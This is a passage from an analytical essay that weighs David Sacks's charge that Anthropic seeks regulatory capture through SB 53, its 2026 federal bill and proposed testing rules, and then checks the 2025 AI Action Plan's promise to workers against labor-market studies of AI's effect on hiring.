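The best case for calling this capture is that Anthropic already published its safety protocols, so the law made its existing practice mandatory for others too. Compliance is also partly a fixed cost, which weighs less on a bigger company. If it came to $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.07 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. And once a state has a reporting system, a later legislature can lower the threshold.

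The best argument against Sacks's charge is SB 53's exemption. Yandle's sign of a bootlegger is a rule that spares existing firms and burdens new ones, and SB 53 does the reverse. The competitors it burdens are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can afford to publish a document. Anthropic may have gained a small advantage over them, but Sacks didn't accuse it of that.

#### The moratorium on state laws

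In 2025 the administration's budget bill contained a provision to block state AI regulation for ten years. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Sacks reasonably worries that if fifty states write fifty different laws, only large companies will be able to hire the lawyers needed to follow them all. But Amodei says Anthropic would prefer a single national standard, which would help small companies most. The Senate vote also makes it hard to hold Anthropic "principally responsible", because a company would need extraordinary influence to win over 99 senators. The senators had their own reasons, including the states' wish to make their own laws.

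#### Anthropic's 2026 bill

The dispute moved to Congress in 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators would need no license. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

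Sacks objected to the bill's reach. It treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system, and he argued that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the point on November 30, when he put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

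A rough calculation supports him. If an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training runs cost about this much:

| Operations | Cost of the computing | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | Threshold in Anthropic's bill |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | Threshold in SB 53 |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | Leading models, on Sacks's estimate |

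A well-funded startup can spend $14 million on a training run. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million after four years, while the threshold stays the same. The best evidence for Sacks's charge is that Anthropic itself drafted a rule that could apply to far smaller companies.

How much regulation would hurt small developers depends on what it requires of them and whether a revenue exemption like SB 53's protects them. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". On that view, the dispute is about which companies the bill should cover, and Congress can change that. Regulatory capture is also a strange explanation for a bill that safety advocates consider too weak, unless Anthropic wanted a mild federal law that would displace tougher state laws. Such a law would suit all the large developers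 and many small ones.

#### Approval and open models

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is more likely than disclosure to entrench large companies. When Amodei published it in June 2026, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News objected that testing would be too expensive for open-source models. In August Amodei answered an investor who had criticized him on the All-In podcast. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue, training cost or capability.

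Sacks responded by calling an AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licenses, and predicted long waits for approval. Delay does more damage to a startup with a year's cash than to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Kahn, who reported the exchange, sided with Amodei and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But opening a restaurant takes far less money than training a frontier model, so restaurants can survive a fixed cost that might put an AI startup out of business.

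Anthropic has most to gain from restrictions on open models, because businesses can run those models without paying it. In July 2026 Sacks accused the company of not wanting "to have the competition". He was objecting to labeling Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property, which he said would frighten off American developers who build on them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) gives his examples, the coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines, which both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A month later he warned that even voluntary testing standards could become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage, a "Trojan horse" in the words of Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks.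 It is unclear whether any rule can do both, since a developer can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Who stands to gain

Sacks had his own financial interests in AI. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocked him for worrying about everyone's regulatory capture except his own. Craft Ventures moved to sell its stakes in Meta and Elon Musk's xAI when he became an adviser, but he kept many other investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the article's conclusions.

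An investor who helps write policy for the industry he invests in can capture regulation more directly than a company that lobbies from outside, but that doesn't mean he has. The moratorium, for instance, would have freed nearly every AI developer, including Anthropic, from state rules, so it is hard to connect to particular holdings.

Both camps also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that supports candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic is trying to influence the rules, as Sacks says, but on these figures its opponents started with several times as much money.

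### Sacks's position in September 2026

Sacks stepped down as AI czar in March 2026 and became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House but doesn't make rules. His view of AI fears changed little. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Sacks told them to go ahead. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his advice that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he opposed any favor in return. He wrote that they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would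 replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from defective products.

The word "cartel" fits better here than it did in 2025, because leading companies that agree to hold back their products are doing what cartels do, whatever their reasons. But Sacks's advice is also awkward, because an agreement between competitors might get them into trouble with antitrust law, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

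His preference for liability over approval is a serious position on safety, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But it offers nothing to people who lose their jobs, because product liability compensates people harmed by a faulty product, and a worker whose employer replaces her with AI that works well has nobody to sue.

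## The 2025 AI Action Plan's promise to workers and the job figures since

In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, Sacks and two other officials promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Sacks had been more careful on his podcast two months earlier, when he made exceptions for drivers and basic customer support.

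### The plan's text

The plan does not call fear of job loss regulatory capture. Its closest passage quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a promising technology. He was describing the effects of regulation, not anyone's motives. Vance went further elsewhere in the speech, saying that when a large company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether they would benefit the public or the company. But he discussed jobs separately, saying the administration refused to see AI as a technology that would inevitably automate away the workforce.

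In the section on workers, the administration declares a "worker-first AI agenda". It also expects AI to change work in every industry and occupation, and it recommends five main measures:

- **AI skills in training programs.** Federal departments should make AI skills a core aim of the education and training money they already hand out, including money for apprenticeships.
- **Tax-free training.** The Treasury should clarify that employers can often pay for a worker's AI training without the worker owing tax on it.
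- **Federal statistics.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and other agencies should use data they already collect to study AI's effects on hiring, displacement and wages.
- **An AI Workforce Research Hub.** The Labor Department should set up a center that publishes regular analyses and plans for a range of possible effects, from small to large.
- **Rapid retraining.** The Labor Department should fund retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and help states train workers who are at risk of losing theirs.

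The last measure is hard to reconcile with "not replacing it", because if AI only complemented work, nobody would need retraining after being displaced by it. The introduction may have been describing the effect on the country as a whole, in which case some people could still lose out. But the plan also directs the Pentagon to list the work it most wants to automate and to switch permanently to AI, as fast as practicable, wherever automation succeeds. The people who did that work might get other duties, but AI would have replaced their work.

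The plan provides no new money for the five measures. The Labor Department is to fund retraining "where appropriate" from discretionary funds it already has, and the trial programs rely on existing laws.

### The criticism about worker protections

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) reported the main criticism two days after the plan came out. Employment lawyers pointed out that the plan left out discrimination, pay and other legal problems that can arise when employers use AI, which the Biden administration had tried to address. The plan calls for statisticians to study AI's effect on wages but gives workers no new rights.

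This criticism is fair, but much of it concerns people who have a job or are applying for one. A rule against biased hiring software would not help a bookkeeper whose employer no longer needs bookkeepers. Protections such as advance notice, severance pay and the wage insurance that Amodei later proposed would help her, but the plan has none of those either.

The administration's answer is that training and new jobs will look after workers. When the plan came out, then labor secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer said in a Department of Labor statement that AI literacy and skills training would equip Americans to succeed. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025), her deputy, Keith Sonderling, described AI as a tool that could open up new high-paying jobs. By August 2026 Sonderling was acting secretary, and he told Axios that he expected "more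 augmentation in jobs" as well as new jobs. He also said the country had 530,000 registered apprentices, about half of Trump's goal. That figure covers apprentices of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people displaced by AI have found an apprenticeship.

### What the administration had done by late 2026

The administration has made clear progress on training. In February 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) published a framework for teaching people to use AI. In April it signed an agreement with the National Science Foundation, which had announced up to $224 million for a program to spread AI skills and tools, according to the Department of Labor. That is a little over a dollar per American worker. The same month, the Department of Labor (2026) invited bids for a contract of up to five years to add AI skills to apprenticeships and opened a website to help employers do the same.

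These programs mostly teach people to work with AI. They suit workers whose jobs AI complements, such as a nurse who spends less time on paperwork. They are less useful to someone in a shrinking occupation, who needs an employer that is hiring.

The research hub has moved more slowly. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, explains why it could matter. Some economists expect modest effects on employment in the near term, while others, along with several leading AI developers, warn of large effects within one to five years. A government that guesses wrong could be unprepared for mass displacement, or could lack the skilled workers it needs to adopt AI.

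In April 2026 a department official said that the hub would go public in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that two senators, one from each party, were still pressing for better data in July. In late August, thirteen months after the plan directed agencies to study the question with data they already had, Sonderling conceded that "the government does not have the data". He said that large companies do, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon had begun to share theirs, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He promised to publish the findings. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners but still describes the hub in the future tense.

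Asking the companies makes sense because they can see how customers use AI long before surveys can measure it. But several of the partners, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, sell AI or the chips that run it, and they gain if the public believes that AI is harmless to jobs. Anthropic is not a partner. If a financial interest is a reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings, it is also a reason to check the reassuring data that these partners supply.

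The government's own figures have also become less precise because fewer people and firms now answer BLS surveys. In the summer of 2025 Trump fired the head of the BLS, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists of different political views warned that such interference could destroy confidence in the numbers. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a longtime BLS economist, Brett Matsumoto, to the post.

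### The evidence that AI has not raised unemployment

The broad figures have been good for the administration, with no mass unemployment so far. In June 2026, unemployment was 4.2 percent, there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest in decades. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its estimates for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

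Economists at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, looked for earlier signs of disruption. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025), Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues measured how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix was only about one percentage point higher than in the early years of the internet, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT existed.

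That is good evidence against a general upheaval by the summer of 2025, but it could miss losses in small groups. If young people in the occupations most exposed to AI made up 1 percent of all workers and lost a sixth of their jobs, the occupational mix would shift by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and several other institutions surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026). More than 80 percent reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, although those who have seen little effect so far may be poor judges of what more capable systems will do.

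The most awkward finding for Amodei comes from his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He saw no significant effect on the American labor market so far and, as Lichtenberg reported, did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

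McCrory's explanation is that AI is good at some tasks and bad at others that seem no harder. Claude does not handle all the tasks listed for any occupation in the Labor Department's catalog. Whole occupations are therefore unlikely to disappear soon, but employers can still cut jobs within them.

McCrory's comparison also misses people who have never had a job. The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate looking for her first one can't raise the unemployment rate of the exposed group. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), he and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff had estimated that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, so chance could still explain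 it.

### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays low

A company with 1,000 office workers might hire 100 people each year to replace the 100 who retire or leave. If it uses AI to cover some of the work one year and hires only 70, it will have 970 workers without having laid anyone off.

Suppose that of the 30 people it would have hired, 20 take jobs in shops, hospitals or construction, five go back to school, and five keep looking. Only the five still looking count as unemployed, because the official rate includes only people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it (or are waiting to return after a temporary layoff). The company therefore has 30 fewer office jobs, but unemployment rises by only five people. Built In's *Can New Graduates Compete With AI?* suggests that graduate school is a realistic option for some of the 30.

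This partly supports Andreessen's argument, since most of the 30 found other work. But a law graduate who works in a shop may earn much less than she would have in an office, and the unemployment rate doesn't measure that loss.

### The Stanford study of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6 percent among people aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6 to 9 percent among older workers. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak.

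Those figures alone don't show that AI is the cause. Rising interest rates might have hit companies that employ many young programmers especially hard. The researchers therefore compared young workers within the same firm at the same time. If a firm cuts all its hiring because borrowing has become expensive, the cut affects exposed and unexposed occupations alike, so the comparison cancels it out. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations still fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. In a revised version that November, the researchers put the fall at 16 percent.

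The paper also separated occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those in which they mostly use it to help them work or learn. The decline was concentrated in the first group. This bears on the Action Plan's promise because it suggests that AI complements some work and replaces other work. It also supports Palihapitiya's remark on the podcast about a tough market for new graduates.

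The within-firm comparison doesn't rule out causes that affect one occupation more than another inside the same firm. A company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021, for example, might later cut back on programmers but not on receptionists. A similar pattern remained when technology companies and computer jobs were excluded, which weakens that explanation but doesn't eliminate every version of it. The timing also raises some doubt about AI's role, because the decline began when few firms had put AI to serious use. ADP's clients are also not a perfect sample of American employers.

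A relative fall of 16 percent is large for the people affected, but they are a narrow group. The fall is consistent with both the Yale and McCrory findings, because neither method would easily detect slower hiring of people in their early twenties.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 report covers a much larger group. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor research organization and one of the hub's 41 partners, wrote it with RAISE US, a group co-founded by Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary. The researchers projected white-collar employment to the present from its 2005 to 2019 growth. They found that the country has about 31.9 million such jobs, instead of the 33.4 million it would have if that growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers concluded the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

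White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for a little under half of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The other 800,000 would exist if growth had continued at its earlier pace. Even if every missing job meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher, far from the 10 to 20 percent in Amodei's forecast.

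The estimate depends heavily on the trend. If something other than AI had slowed white-collar growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019, that would explain the whole gap. An aging population could account for part of such a slowdown, and the researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, too early for AI to have caused much of it. The gap reflects the combined effect of everything that changed, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

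The report contains somewhat better evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share in the whole economy had barely changed. If the average in an industry was 20 percent, the share would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. That drop is small, and the average includes 2021 and 2022, when some of these industries were hiring unusually fast. But it points in the same direction as the Stanford study, which used different data.

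The evidence so far supports the administration on total employment but contradicts its unqualified promise that AI will not replace work. If slower hiring is the main problem, the plan's retraining measures address only part of it, because graduates with new skills still need employers to hire them. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, has proposed that the government use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to compensating people in cash for lost jobs, and argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. His proposal would cost far more than the plan's measures, but it would create jobs for retrained workers to fill.
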